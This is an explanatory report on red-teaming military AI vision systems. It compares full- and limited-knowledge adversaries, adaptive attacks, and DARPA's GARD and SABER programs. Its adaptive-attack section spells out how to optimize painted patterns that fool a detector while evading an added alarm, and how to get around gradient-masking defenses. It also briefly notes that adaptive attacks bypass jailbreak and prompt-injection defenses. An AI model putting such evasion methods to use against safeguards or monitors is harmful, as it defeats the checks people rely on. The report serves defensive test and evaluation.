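A defense's score against an attack with full knowledge of the system is a lower bound on its score against less informed attacks only if the full-knowledge attack comes close to the worst possible change. Otherwise the score may be high because the attack was weak, which testers can easily miss. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that some defenses had only made the usual attack calculation fail, and its attacks got past seven of the nine defenses it examined from one conference.

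The weaker attackers must also stay within the same limit, D, on changes to the input. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that identifies speakers by their voices, using recordings in Mandarin. It was right 82 percent of the time on untouched recordings. A sophisticated attack that adds static too faint to notice cut this to 70 percent. Ordinary static cut it to 56 percent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate, which throws away some of the sound, cut it to 32 percent. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the sophisticated attack was developed to fool transcription software, not this system. But even a perfect version would have been limited to faint changes, while the crude methods were not. So a test plan that includes an adversary with a captured model still has to include one who uses nets and decoys, because attacks limited to paint don't cover nets.

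Finally, the strongest adversary in the form may well take less work to simulate than the other painting adversary. Testers who imitate a poorly informed enemy must collect pictures, label them, and train a substitute model. Testers who may use the real model can skip all of that, and the Department of Defense's AI manual already provides for their access to it.

### The case against

The argument for full knowledge assumes that somebody would bother to carry out such an attack. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a team from universities, Meta and the security company Norton, doubted this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). The gradient is the result of the pixel calculation described earlier, which normally requires the model's weights. They argued that abundant real-world evidence shows attackers using simple tactics against machine learning. Their evidence included the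 100 phishing pages described earlier and an analysis of a 2021 contest in defeating phishing detectors.

This is good evidence about people who make phishing pages but weaker evidence about armies. Criminals can move on to another victim if a detector stops them, while an army that has to cross a particular valley can't. Criminals also rarely have a copy of the detector. And the 100 pages came from samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, so they exclude the most successful attacks, which would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless.

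Later papers have repeated the claim more often than they have tested it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) restates that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify an attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same group for the same point. It does add three reasons of its own, which apply to software that watches a computer network for intruders:

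- A real attacker can't see a deployed model's gradients.
- Outsiders can't easily send such a system queries.
- The properties of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely.

The first two no longer hold for the drone once the enemy recovers an intact one. The third has a real-world counterpart in the physical limits on paint.

Whether the attacker computes gradients may matter less than the argument suggests. The 2025 malware study considers an attacker who makes random changes without computing gradients, checks which one works best, and continues from there. That attacker needs a copy of the detector or some other way to check results. For the drone, then, the entries for weights and queries matter more than whether the enemy's engineers have read the research papers.

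The RAND study's field test provides the strongest evidence against the painted-vehicle attack. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker complete knowledge of three vehicle detection models. They printed patterned patches, attached them to a Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights up to 400 feet. Adding patches digitally to stored pictures had cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors, the patches interfered with detection at low altitude, and at about 100 feet the models detected the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

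The researchers concluded that an enemy would need patches the size of football fields to hide from distant surveillance, and that a moving vehicle could not carry a useful pattern on its roof or in its camouflage paint. This is an objection to the hypothetical case in which paint defeats the drone. They also said that a patch that worked in 99 percent of frames would still fail about once every 3.3 seconds in 30-frame-per-second video, often enough for software to follow the vehicle.

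The objection is weaker for a small drone than for a high-flying aircraft. The patch is limited by how finely the camera sees it, so a lens with twice the magnification would show the same detail from twice as far, at 200 feet. A reconnaissance drone looking for hidden vehicles may also fly low. The figure of 3.3 seconds also depends on the assumption that errors in successive frames are unrelated. But successive frames show the same paint from nearly the same angle, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next, and the drone might miss the vehicle for a whole pass. The test used only one patch method, from 2019, and one vehicle. Better patterns might work from higher up, though better detectors might resist them.

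*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also says that academic attacks may fail in real conditions, but its source is the RAND study, not a second field test. It emphasizes cyberattacks against the AI portion of a system, which it describes as often more practical than mathematical attacks if the attacker has cyber access.

The objection about money is that range time is scarce. The National Academies acknowledge that the Air Force can't test for everything and that strong cyber defense is the first protection against many attacks on AI. Cheap methods can also do plenty of damage. In the RAND study, simulated corner reflectors (small metal shapes that show up as bright spots on radar) cut a radar vehicle detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100, in an attack that required no knowledge of the model. After retraining, the score rose to 56. A test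 budget spent entirely on optimized patterns would have missed this serious but fixable weakness.

A full-knowledge test can also lead an army to reject a system for the wrong reason. Suppose two companies offer drones, and both detectors' scores fall almost to zero in a digital test against an attacker who has the weights. This result is common for models without special defenses, so the test doesn't help the army choose. If the army has also set a pass mark, it buys neither drone, and the platoon goes back to searching with binoculars, which a net can also defeat. The 2023 paper on managing attack risks treats the design of the larger system and its procedures as a possible defense. A soldier checking the video or a radar covering the same field could make up for a fragile detector. Zhang and colleagues expected that a printed patch would not fool a radar.

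### Using full and limited knowledge in different tests

Most of this dispute is about what a single test should prove, but testers run more than one. They can give a small team the full model in a cooperative test and give the opposing force a more limited description in the adversarial test with the platoon. A score near zero in the cooperative test is then a reason to look more closely, not necessarily to reject the drone.

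A program office that believes optimized paint won't work in the field should still want a test that gives the attackers full knowledge of the models. The patches' failure above 100 feet in the RAND field test was reassuring because the attackers had complete copies of the models. If they had worked from substitutes, the patches could have failed because of the height or because the substitutes were poor, and nobody could have told which.

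The order of the tests can also save money. If a competent team with the model, paint and a month can't find a pattern that works on an outdoor vehicle, the testers can leave optimized paint out of the expensive exercise with the platoon. If the team does find one, the testers have a reason to pay to include it. Using the bound to decide what to test next is better than using it as a pass mark, as long as the team's attack was strong enough for the bound to hold.

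The Department of Defense's survivability manual gives testers a basis for using a painted pattern from bench tests in range tests. Operational test agencies are to use "known and newly discovered exposures or vulnerabilities" to try to degrade critical functions while users carry out their missions. On any ordinary reading, a pattern that defeats the detector on the bench is a newly discovered vulnerability. This clause supports including the pattern more strongly than the clause on validated courses of action, which depends on how an intelligence analyst worded the threat. But the two clauses are close together in the manual, and a program office could still argue that the validated threat limits which vulnerabilities count.

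On the range, the testers could paint a few vehicles with the captured-model pattern and a few with the substitute-model pattern, and hide the rest under nets. The extra vehicles would add little to the cost of an exercise already taking place. The platoon shouldn't know which vehicles are painted. This fits with the manual, under which test plans assess how much the defenders know in advance.

Suppose the detector misses nearly all the painted vehicles, but a soldier watching the video spots most of them and the platoon succeeds. The drone might reasonably pass, but the army would also have learned that the drone depends on that soldier, which an adversarial test with nets alone wouldn't have revealed. The army would then have good reason to be careful about a later version that sends targets straight to the artillery without anyone watching.

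Someone still has to decide how much the results against the captured-model adversary should count in the final judgment, and that depends on how likely the enemy is to get the model and how soon. Analysts and testers can reasonably disagree about this. Separate tests at least let them argue about the likelihood without first arguing about whether the attack works.

### Signs of a poorly specified adversary

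The most obvious sign of an underspecified adversary is a plan that gives only the name of an attack technique. For example, the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel in a picture by a fixed amount, but unless the plan gives that amount, a reader can't tell whether the attack is barely visible or ruins the picture. The RAND classifier experiment used this method, and its ground rules let the attacker change every pixel but don't specify by how much. Its five scores are useful for comparing kinds of attacker knowledge, but not for comparing them with another system's scores.

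A plan can also describe the adversary's knowledge in detail without specifying how much effort the adversary will make. If the attack then fails, a reader of the report can't tell whether the team gave up early. The cyber testers record their time at the keyboard, including time spent on unsuccessful attacks, and that would be a good practice to follow here.

The entry "no knowledge of the model" is also poorly supported if the explanation is that the model is secret. That explanation describes the army's hopes for its security and leaves out the enemy's skill and opportunities. An entry based on evidence might record that the enemy has no intact drone yet but that its engineers can build a substitute from published designs.

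Testers sometimes specify the adversary's knowledge correctly but attack the wrong copy of the AI model. Developers often compress a model to fit on a small computer, such as one on a drone, and the compressed version can behave differently from the laboratory version. The Department of Defense's AI manual has evaluators consider the effects of compression and conversion. A white-box test of the laboratory version is a transfer attack on the drone's version, so the specification should give the exact version that the team attacked.

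Finally, a planner may copy the same adversary from one program to the next. An adversary who may alter 5 percent of the pixels makes some sense for software that sorts uploaded photographs. For a drone looking at a tank, the useful limits are how many square meters the adversary can paint, how many days they have in a workshop, and how far away the camera is.

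## Attacking the system with methods that adapt to it

A completed form specifies what the adversary knows and may do, but the quality of the attack still depends on the red team. One team could download a standard attack program, run it against the drone's detector and record the score. Another could study this particular drone, design an attack around its weak points and improve it until more work stops helping. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. The two teams can report very different scores for the same drone under the same limits.

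Suppose the company that makes the invented drone hears about pattern attacks and adds a defense. A small second model scores how artificial the textures in each picture look before the picture reaches the vehicle detector. If the score is above a set threshold, the software asks the soldier to check the video. The company tests this alarm on 100 patterns from published research, and it catches 95.

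The researchers finished those patterns before the alarm existed, so they had no reason to try to get past it, unlike the enemy's engineers, who find the alarm beside the detector on the captured computer.

### Writing the attack as an optimization problem

An adaptive red team starts by reading the defense's code to work out what the defense relies on. This alarm relies on optimized patterns looking noisier than ordinary paint, so it won't go off if the team can find a smooth pattern that still fools the detector.

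The team then writes its goal as a number that a computer can increase. Against the detector alone, that number would be the detector's error. With the alarm added, the team wants a high error and a low alarm score together, from everywhere the drone might fly:

maximize over d in D: average over v in V of [ L(f(v(x + d)), y) − λ · g(v(x + d)) ]

- x is a picture of the unpainted vehicle, and d is the change that the paint makes to it.
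- D is the set of changes the form allows, such as ten square meters of paint in six colors.
- v is one way the drone might see the vehicle, with a particular height, angle, light and blur, and V is the collection of all the views the team wants to cover.
- f gives the detector's report on a picture, and y is the correct report, "tank".
- L is the loss, which grows as the detector's report gets further from the correct one.
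- g is the alarm's score.
- λ is a number the team chooses to set how much weight it gives to keeping the alarm quiet.

The computer solves this by taking repeated small steps, as in the basic evasion attack. Averaging over V is the expectation over transformation technique described earlier.

If λ is too small, the pattern fools the detector but sets off the alarm, and if it's too large, the search produces dull paint that doesn't hide the vehicle. The team therefore runs the search with several values of λ and keeps the pattern with the highest share of simulated passes on which the drone neither marks the vehicle nor asks the soldier to check. That share belongs in the test report, because the formula is only a way to find the pattern.

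Other defenses require different changes to the formula. If the drone cleans up each picture before the detector sees it, the cleaning becomes part of f. If it also shifts or resizes pictures at random, the team adds those random changes to V and averages over them. Some defenses include a step that gives the attacker no useful direction, such as rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. The team can replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the direction, then use the real step when counting successes.

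### Knowing when the attack is good enough

The team raises its attack budget in stages and watches the count. With made-up figures for the drone and its alarm, the record might look like this:

| Search effort for each pattern | Passes out of 100 on which the painted vehicle escapes |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 12 |
| 100 steps | 41 |
| 1,000 steps | 68 |
| 10,000 steps | 71 |
| 10,000 steps, best of 20 fresh starts | 72 |

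A team that stopped the attack after 10 steps would report that the drone handled 88 percent of passes. The more accurate figure is 28 percent, with the same drone, paint and attacker knowledge. The attack's success rate levels off after about 1,000 steps, and the last twentyfold increase in work makes the attack succeed on one more pass.

A weak attack can make a system look sturdier than it is but not less sturdy, except by chance in small samples.

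A plateau isn't proof that the team has found the best attack, because a broken attack stops improving too. The 2018 study *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes warning signs that testers can check cheaply:

- The attack should succeed more often as the team allows larger changes, and nearly always with no limit at all. With unlimited paint the team could make the tank look like a road.
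- Many small steps should beat one large step.
- An attack that uses the real weights should beat one built on a substitute model.
- Random guessing shouldn't find failures that the optimized attack missed.

It also helps to run the same attack on the detector with its alarm switched off. If the attack still fails, the fault is probably in the attack code.

Even a sound attack that fails leaves some doubt, since a cleverer team might have succeeded. As the Department of Defense warns in its 2025 guidebook for developmental testers, models are sensitive to small changes in input, which makes it hard to generalize from particular tests. The guidebook recommends formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about how software behaves, as a complement to physical testing. A proof that no change in D can alter the answer on a certain share of pictures would limit the uncertainty from the other side:

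share proven safe ≤ true share safe ≤ share that survived the attack

The gap between the two ends can be wide in practice. Proofs of this kind work best for small models and tiny pixel changes, so they are far from covering a painted tank seen from many angles.

### What adaptive attacks did to published defenses

The best evidence of how far fixed attacks mislead comes from researchers who retested defenses that others had already tested and published. In the 2018 study, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past seven of nine such defenses, six completely and one partly. All seven depended on spoiling the attacker's gradient. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness that kept changing the gradient's direction, and some passed the gradient through so many calculations that it shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

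One of the six defenses resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. When the attackers averaged over the random changes, as in the formula above, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Both defenses that didn't depend on a spoiled gradient trained their models on attacked pictures, and the better one got only about half of the pictures right under attack.

Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues tested thirteen newer defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and got past all of them, although the inventors had generally tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single method worked on every defense. They concluded that people have to tailor the attack to each defense and can't rely on a standard program alone.

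*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the newest re-evaluation, deals with language models rather than pictures. It reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defenses against jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, and against prompt injections, which are planted instructions. The Department of Defense's AI manual leaves prompt injections out of its list. The attacker in the missile defense dispute also has the advantage of moving second.

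These results don't establish a failure rate for defenses in general. The 2020 group chose its thirteen defenses partly because they made good teaching examples, and the attackers in both image studies were unusually skilled and knew exactly how the defenses worked. Most of the images were also small, and the changes to them were too faint to notice, unlike paint on a hull.

The studies are better evidence about who should run the test. The people who invented these defenses wrote the first attacks on them, and had less reason than an outsider to keep trying after an attack failed. If the drone company attacks its own alarm and reports a 95 percent catch rate, the army learns more about the company's attack than about the alarm. A separate team with the code and a month to work would produce a more believable figure.

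### Losses between the computer and the field

An enemy in the field has to paint its pattern on a real object, and the weather and the camera lens can alter the pattern before the detector sees it. In 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk military research, invited bids for a program to attack AI systems in realistic conditions. The invitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), states that most laboratory studies assume the attacker already has the model's weights and can alter its input directly. These studies also usually treat each picture separately, although on a battlefield the light, weather, distance and viewing angle keep changing. DARPA regards the laboratory results as an upper bound on how well such attacks would work, and considers it an open question whether they would reach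 that bound in practice.

Geometry explains much of the drop that Zhang and colleagues measured when they took their patches outdoors. From 100 meters up, a camera that looks straight down with a 60-degree field of view sees a strip about 115 meters across. If its pictures are 4,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 3 centimeters of ground. Many detectors shrink the picture first to save computing. At 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers nearly 12 centimeters, and a pattern of 10-centimeter squares blurs into a flat color. From 400 meters, each pixel in the shrunk picture covers about 46 centimeters, and a tank 3.5 meters wide is fewer than eight pixels across.

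A red team can respond by designing coarser patterns, which is one reason to include distance in V. But eight pixels across the hull allow few patterns. The detector also has only those eight pixels to recognize the tank by, so flying higher makes the task harder for both the red team and the detector. It would help the testers to know whether there is a range of heights at which the detector still finds ordinary vehicles but misses painted ones, and whether the platoon flies at those heights.

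Printing causes a different loss, because printers and paints can't reproduce every color on a screen, and sunlight reflecting off a glossy surface can wash out the pattern. The team can measure the colors its paints produce and restrict D to those. Materials may also help, and DARPA's invitation gives a glare-resistant printing material with accurate color as an example of a technology bidders could offer.

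The team should record the score at each stage: on a computer, with a printed sheet in front of the drone's own camera, with a parked vehicle outdoors, and with a moving vehicle in an exercise. If the attack fails in the exercise, the team can tell whether the pattern, the paint or the viewing conditions were responsible. If it recorded only the final score, it could credit the detector for a failure the printer caused.

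The same kind of search is useful even without an enemy. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) describes DeepTest, a method that searches through realistic changes in brightness, contrast, scale and rotation for combinations that make a model fail. Running a search like this first would show the testers how much ordinary weather degrades the detector, before they attribute any further drop in performance to the paint.

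Adding sensors can make an attack harder or easier, depending on how the software combines them. Suppose a painted vehicle escapes a drone's daylight camera on 70 percent of passes but its thermal camera on only 10 percent, because ordinary paint barely changes how warm a vehicle looks. Suppose also that the two cameras' misses are independent. If the software marks anything that either camera finds, the vehicle escapes on 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 percent of passes. If the software marks a vehicle only when both cameras agree, perhaps to cut false alarms, the vehicle escapes on 1 − (0.3 × 0.9), or 73 percent, which is slightly worse for the drone than using the daylight camera alone. Testing only the daylight camera's model would not reveal the difference between these two cases.

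Transfer attacks lose more effectiveness because the team can't calculate L for a detector it doesn't have. Attackers usually train several substitutes and average the loss over them, since a pattern that fools five detectors is more likely to fool a sixth. Inside knowledge made only a modest difference in the RAND classifier experiment, but the attacks there were digital. Paint and distance would weaken an attack further, and nobody has shown that they weaken informed and uninformed attacks equally.

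Testers sometimes know as little as an outside attacker. According to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation*, the department may not have access to the data that a company used to train and test its model. The operational test office has paid for research on testing under these conditions. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes work by several universities on evaluating AI systems when testers have little or no detailed understanding of the algorithms. The researchers also worked on automating penetration tests and planned to try their methods on defense products the following year. The access rules in the department's 2024 AI manual should make it less common for testers to lack this information.

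There is little outdoor evidence on military systems. DARPA's program summary, *SABER*, says that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the operational risks remain largely unknown. The RAND test doesn't contradict this, since it filmed a Jeep from a researcher's drone and involved no unit carrying out a mission. Estimates of how often a transfer attack would succeed against a military detector, in bad weather and with several sensors running, are therefore still mostly guesswork.

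### GARD and the Pentagon AI office's test tools

In 2019 DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program to develop defenses that would hold against many kinds of deception. One reason, according to DARPA (2019), was that existing defenses protected against specific attacks defined in advance, the weakness that the 2018 re-evaluation had just documented. According to DARPA's program summary, *GARD*, attacks also kept getting stronger against countermeasures while requiring less and less knowledge of the target.

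Intel led one of the teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology and described the effort as a four-year, multimillion-dollar project. The operational test office, DOT&E, also followed the program. *GARD* (2022), a short notice on its website, lists the program's aims as finding the theoretical basis for spotting vulnerabilities in machine learning systems and describing the properties that make them more robust.

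GARD's most lasting product may be its testing tools. In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released the program's evaluation testbed, datasets and tools to the public so that other researchers could attack their own defenses under shared conditions. One of the datasets, APRICOT, consists of more than a thousand photographs of printed patterns in public places, taken at various distances and angles and in different light. Researchers can use it to test a defense against real printed patterns without printing any. The patterns fooled the models they were made for and sometimes other models, but the photographs are fixed, so a defense that handles all of them has passed a test against old patterns, like the alarm in the invented case.

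The program's tools then went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the office could adapt them to military uses. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing in 2025 because the work was ending. GARD's public products are methods, software and data, and no public score shows how much its defenses improved a military system.

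The AI office has built a collection of open-source test software, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. One part adapts the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks that GARD also supported, for government testers who work with image classifiers and object detectors. Another part simulates natural changes in images, such as blur and the effects of different sensor settings.

Tools like these make the basic checks much easier to run, and a tester with no background in machine learning research could use them to find a badly fragile detector in an afternoon. They won't find the pattern that gets past a new alarm, because nobody has added that alarm to the library. If the 2020 researchers were right that each defense needs its own attack, a toolkit score shows how a system does against a beginner. A test plan should give the tool's name and version, who adapted the attack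 to the system, and how long they spent on it.

### SABER's operational red team

SABER, a DARPA program, moves from defending models to attacking whole systems in the field. DARPA wants to build an AI red team that other parts of the department can copy, and to try it on ground vehicles and drones that the military could field within one to three years. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to bidders, program manager Bastian (2025) states that operational AI red-teaming does not exist.

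He compares AI testing with cyber testing, which has six steps, from understanding a system's security requirements to a full adversarial assessment. For AI, he shows only three early steps, and in the last one people look for vulnerabilities in isolated components. The cooperative penetration test and the adversarial test are missing. He also says the department has no suitable tools, no test ground, and no proper guidelines for certifying and accrediting AI red teams.

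A program manager presenting a new program has good reason to describe the gap as wide, and his slides wouldn't include classified work. But his account fits the public rules, which list attacks on AI without saying how hard testers should try. It also implies that DARPA did not consider the tools from GARD enough for operational tests when it was asking for bids in March 2025.

The red team may attack at many points besides the finished model. Bastian's list includes arranging the scene so that it corrupts later training pictures, interfering with sensors, getting into the training database, changing the model itself, probing it to extract information, and placing a pattern in front of the camera. The program allows hacking and jamming as long as the effect is on the AI. For example, the red team may steal a detector's weights from a drone to design a better pattern, but it may not take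 over a vehicle's steering directly, because that would work equally well on a vehicle without AI.

There are two exercises, each lasting nine months and built around a different system:

| | Ground vehicle exercise | Drone exercise |
|---|---|---|
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed toward a goal | Share of reconnaissance or strike missions that succeed |
| Sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar, and a measure of vegetation | Optical, possibly thermal |
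| Light | Surroundings and the vehicle's own | Surroundings only |
| Movement | Constrained, along the ground | Free, in three dimensions |
| Where attacks can reach it | Along predictable paths | From any direction |
| Planned area | Seattle, Washington | West Point, New York |

Bastian argues that methods that work on both systems should also apply to new battlefield systems. Two systems are a small sample for that claim, although they differ in well-chosen ways.

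Each exercise has four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team may use only existing techniques and tools. In the later ones, it uses methods developed for the program and learns from each round before the next. This schedule could produce the comparison missing from public research. If existing attacks slow the vehicle by 10 percent in month one and new ones by 50 percent in month nine, the difference would show how much a test with known methods overstates the robustness of a real military system.

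DARPA's main measure makes that comparison harder to see, because it combines damage with speed and cost:

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack, so a vehicle that keeps 90 percent of its speed has a P of 0.9. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The three θ values are weights that add up to 1. DARPA wants ARTE to rise above the month-one figure by 10 percent in month three, 20 percent in month six and 40 percent in month nine.

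Suppose the three weights are equal and the baseline has P = 0.9, T = 0.6 and C = 0.6. Their average is 0.7, so ARTE is about 1.43. If the red team halves its time and cost but the vehicle keeps 90 percent of its speed, the average falls to 0.5 and ARTE rises to 2.0, which meets the 40 percent target without slowing the vehicle any further.

This is a reasonable way to manage a red team that has to work quickly on a small budget, but it describes an enemy state poorly, since a state might spend a year on a pattern that defeats every drone an army owns. DARPA plans to set the scaling after each exercise's first experiment and may change the weights between exercises, so the two exercises' ARTE figures won't be comparable either. Bastian also calls 1/ARTE a stand-in for operational security risk, but 1/ARTE falls as the attacks improve. Anyone using the results to judge a vehicle or drone should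 ask for P as a separate figure, along with the time and money spent to achieve it.

The program's approach to what the attackers know is closer to the form in the previous section. The invitation says that the red team will get no login details or model weights in advance, so it would have to steal them or work without them. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), which DARPA published a few weeks later, says that DARPA will try white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last apparently meaning that attackers can't even query the model. It adds that the red team will receive different amounts of information, to study the effect of access. The two statements are consistent if DARPA meant that nobody gets the weights at the start but some experiments supply them later. They don't make clear how the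 red team will get white-box access.

If the red team gets the weights only when its hackers succeed, a failure would show that the weights are hard to steal over a network during a nine-month exercise, but not what an enemy could do after picking up a crashed drone.

Other answers in the document also affect how far the simulated adversary can adapt. DARPA sets no limit on computing in advance but will measure it. The attackers will have to consider effects on several sensors, and DARPA will experiment with how easily the defenders can notice an attack. When a bidder asked whether the red team could watch the vehicle during a run and react to it, DARPA replied that the team would learn from its assessments but that there would be no back-and-forth with the defenders. The program also excludes making the defenders' systems more robust, although DARPA will share feedback with the defenders.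 The exercises will therefore represent an enemy who improves between battles, while the defense doesn't have to change in response.

SABER covers only models that classify or interpret sensor data. DARPA explicitly excluded generative models, so the program won't fill the gap that the department's AI manual leaves for language models.

The published contracts are modest:

| Company | Amount | Dates | Work described publicly |
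|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Up to $4,699,075 | February 2026 to January 2028 | None beyond the program's title |
| BAE Systems | Up to $3,888,370 | February 2026 to January 2028 | Techniques and tools for assessing AI-enabled battlefield systems |
| Kitware | $4 million | Two years, announced May 2026 | Physical attack methods, software and field tests |

The Lockheed Martin and BAE figures come from HigherGov contract records. The Lockheed Martin record, *HR001126CE029*, also lists 51 bids. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) describes the BAE work, and Kitware (2026) announced its own award. The awards total about $12.6 million, not counting the cost of the government team that plans and runs the exercises.

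DARPA pays the attackers, so they don't depend on the program office whose system they attack. That avoids the problem critics saw in the missile defense red teams. The owners of the target systems are less independent, since they are existing DARPA and government research teams that agreed to take part.

DARPA had planned to start in early November 2025, but the two contracts with published dates began in February 2026. If the original 24-month schedule is counted from then, the first ground vehicle experiments would fall in June and August 2026, the next in November 2026, and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. No results were public by early October 2026, and it isn't clear that the first experiments took place on time.

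Few of the results may ever be published. Participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. The agency named the operational test office, US Cyber Command, and the Army office that manages threat systems for tests as intended recipients of the program's work.

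## Approving the simulated adversary, reporting its limits and testing again

Even if a red team has painted a tank so that a drone can't recognize it, the team can't use the tank in an operational test until someone accepts it as a fair representation of the enemy. That usually means comparing it with the real threat.

### What testers should use, and in what order

For space systems, the operational test office (DOT&E) prefers the real enemy system, then an accredited surrogate, then an accredited simulation, and last a white card. Testers aren't supposed to move down this list just because the first choice is inconvenient. Under DOT&E's guidance, the service's acquisition official and the test agency should try to buy or build a missing threat system before the test. If they have to use a lower-ranked option, the evaluation should include caveats about its realism and how much confidence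 it deserves.

It is a little unclear whether this guidance is still current. The office published it with its guidebook for test master plans, and DoD cancelled version 3.1 of that guidebook when it issued its master plan manual in December 2024. A year later, DOT&E's policy page still listed version 3.1a, and it listed guidance on testing autonomy as "currently in development". The binding rules keep the general idea. DoD's 2024 instruction calls for live threats "or their surrogates", and a simulation must be accredited before it replaces a live test.

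In the invented drone case, the first choice would be a vehicle the enemy has painted to defeat this detector, but nobody has one. The second would be a vehicle the testers painted themselves. The third would be to add the pattern to video by computer and feed the video to the drone's own processor. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but the official who accredits it should want proof that simulated paint looks the same to the camera as real paint. Zhang and colleagues' patches worked much better digitally than outdoors, so an unchecked simulation could badly overstate how well the attack works.

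The testers' own painted vehicle is therefore the best option available, and also the one that fits the approval procedure worst.

### What a validation report compares

Validation measures how much a stand-in differs from the real threat, and officials use the result when deciding whether to accredit the stand-in. Each service validates its own stand-ins. The operational test office monitors the validation and approves the use of each stand-in through the test plan.

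The U.S. Navy's *Validation of Navy Threat Simulators, Targets, and Digital Threat Models and Simulations* (2007) describes how engineers compare a finished stand-in with threat data approved by the Defense Intelligence Agency. They measure the stand-in, report each difference from the data, and explain how it affects the test. They return to the report when new intelligence calls for a major change to the stand-in. To avoid bias, the Navy manages validation separately from the programs that develop simulators and targets.

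Suppose a target drone stands in for a cruise missile that flies 9 meters above the sea, but the target can't safely fly below 16 meters. A ship's radar mounted 16 meters up can see an object at height h, in meters, out to roughly:

distance in kilometers = 4.12 × (√16 + √h)

That is 28.8 kilometers for the missile and 33.0 for the target. At 300 meters per second, the crew gets about 14 seconds more warning in the test than it would in combat. Readers can allow for this flaw in the surrogate if they know about it.

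Optimized paint has no enemy original for a validation team to compare it with. Finding an enemy pattern later wouldn't help much, because appearance is the wrong thing to compare. Two patterns that look nothing alike can hide a vehicle equally well, and a pattern that closely resembles the enemy's may fail because a few colors are off.

The testers' pattern also differs from a target drone, which only imitates a threat because it carries no warhead and can't sink the ship. The pattern can actually hide the tank from this detector, and the testers can find out whether it does by flying the detector's drone over it. They are uncertain whether the enemy could make a pattern as good as theirs.

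### Validating the enemy's means

An analyst can investigate that question without seeing any painted vehicles. The approval would then cover the knowledge, people, time and materials that the test gives the adversary, and the red team would be free to produce any pattern it could with those resources.

Parts of this idea have official support. The operational test office wanted DIA to judge which enemies could copy the missile defense red team's countermeasures, and the Defense Science Board's physical limits on a threat could serve as the restrictions on paint. Neither proposed a procedure for accrediting computed attacks on AI, and the survivability and AI manuals don't contain one.

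The Department of Defense's survivability manual does leave room for it. The working group that plans live fire tests must ask an intelligence organization to help identify criteria for accrediting surrogates, and nothing in that duty limits the criteria to physical resemblance. For the captured-model adversary, the working group could ask for a report like this invented one:

| What the test assumes | Evidence an analyst could check | Known difference from the enemy | Likely effect on the test |
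|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the detector | Drones lost behind enemy lines, and reports of units that collect wreckage | The enemy's copy may be one update old | The paint looks more effective than it would be |
| Two engineers for four weeks | Publications and hiring by the enemy's laboratories | A state could assign more people for longer | The paint may look less effective than it would be |
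| One workstation | Computers on sale in the enemy's country | The enemy could use many more | Small, if extra computing had stopped helping the red team |
| Ten square meters of paint in six colors | Samples of paint that the enemy can buy | Tired crews may paint less accurately than testers | The paint looks more effective than it would be |

This keeps the useful part of the Navy's method, which is to report each difference with its effect on the result. It also lets the program office dispute specific points. For example, an office that thinks the enemy has no such engineers can dispute the second row without denying that the pattern works.

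The weakness is that almost any attack looks feasible if the analyst imagines a talented enough team. One check would be to give a second team the same model, paint and time, but not the first team's pattern, and see whether it gets a similar result. If only one exceptional engineer can do it, the test has probably assumed too much skill on the adversary's part. The Navy's separation of validators from developers would also be worth copying, because a red team that has spent a month on a pattern will naturally believe an enemy could have done the same.

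Sometimes the testers can avoid most of the dispute by trying the attack with half the assumed time and then with twice as much. If the drone does badly in both cases, or well in both, the exact figure hardly matters.

### Who may play the enemy

Cyber red teams already use attacks that aren't copied from a known enemy attack, and much of the control in the rules applies to the people who carry out the attacks. Operational tests need a cyber red team that meets the requirements of DoD Instruction 8585.01, and the National Security Agency must certify the team if it works on the department's information networks. For tests that involve jamming, the survivability manual requires teams certified by a military service.

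These rules leave a gap when applied to AI. Engineers who design paint on a workstation to fool a detector don't need to connect to a military network, so the certification requirement wouldn't cover them. A certified cyber team may have nobody who has trained an image model. An attack that steals the detector's weights over a network and then uses them to design the paint would need both kinds of people.

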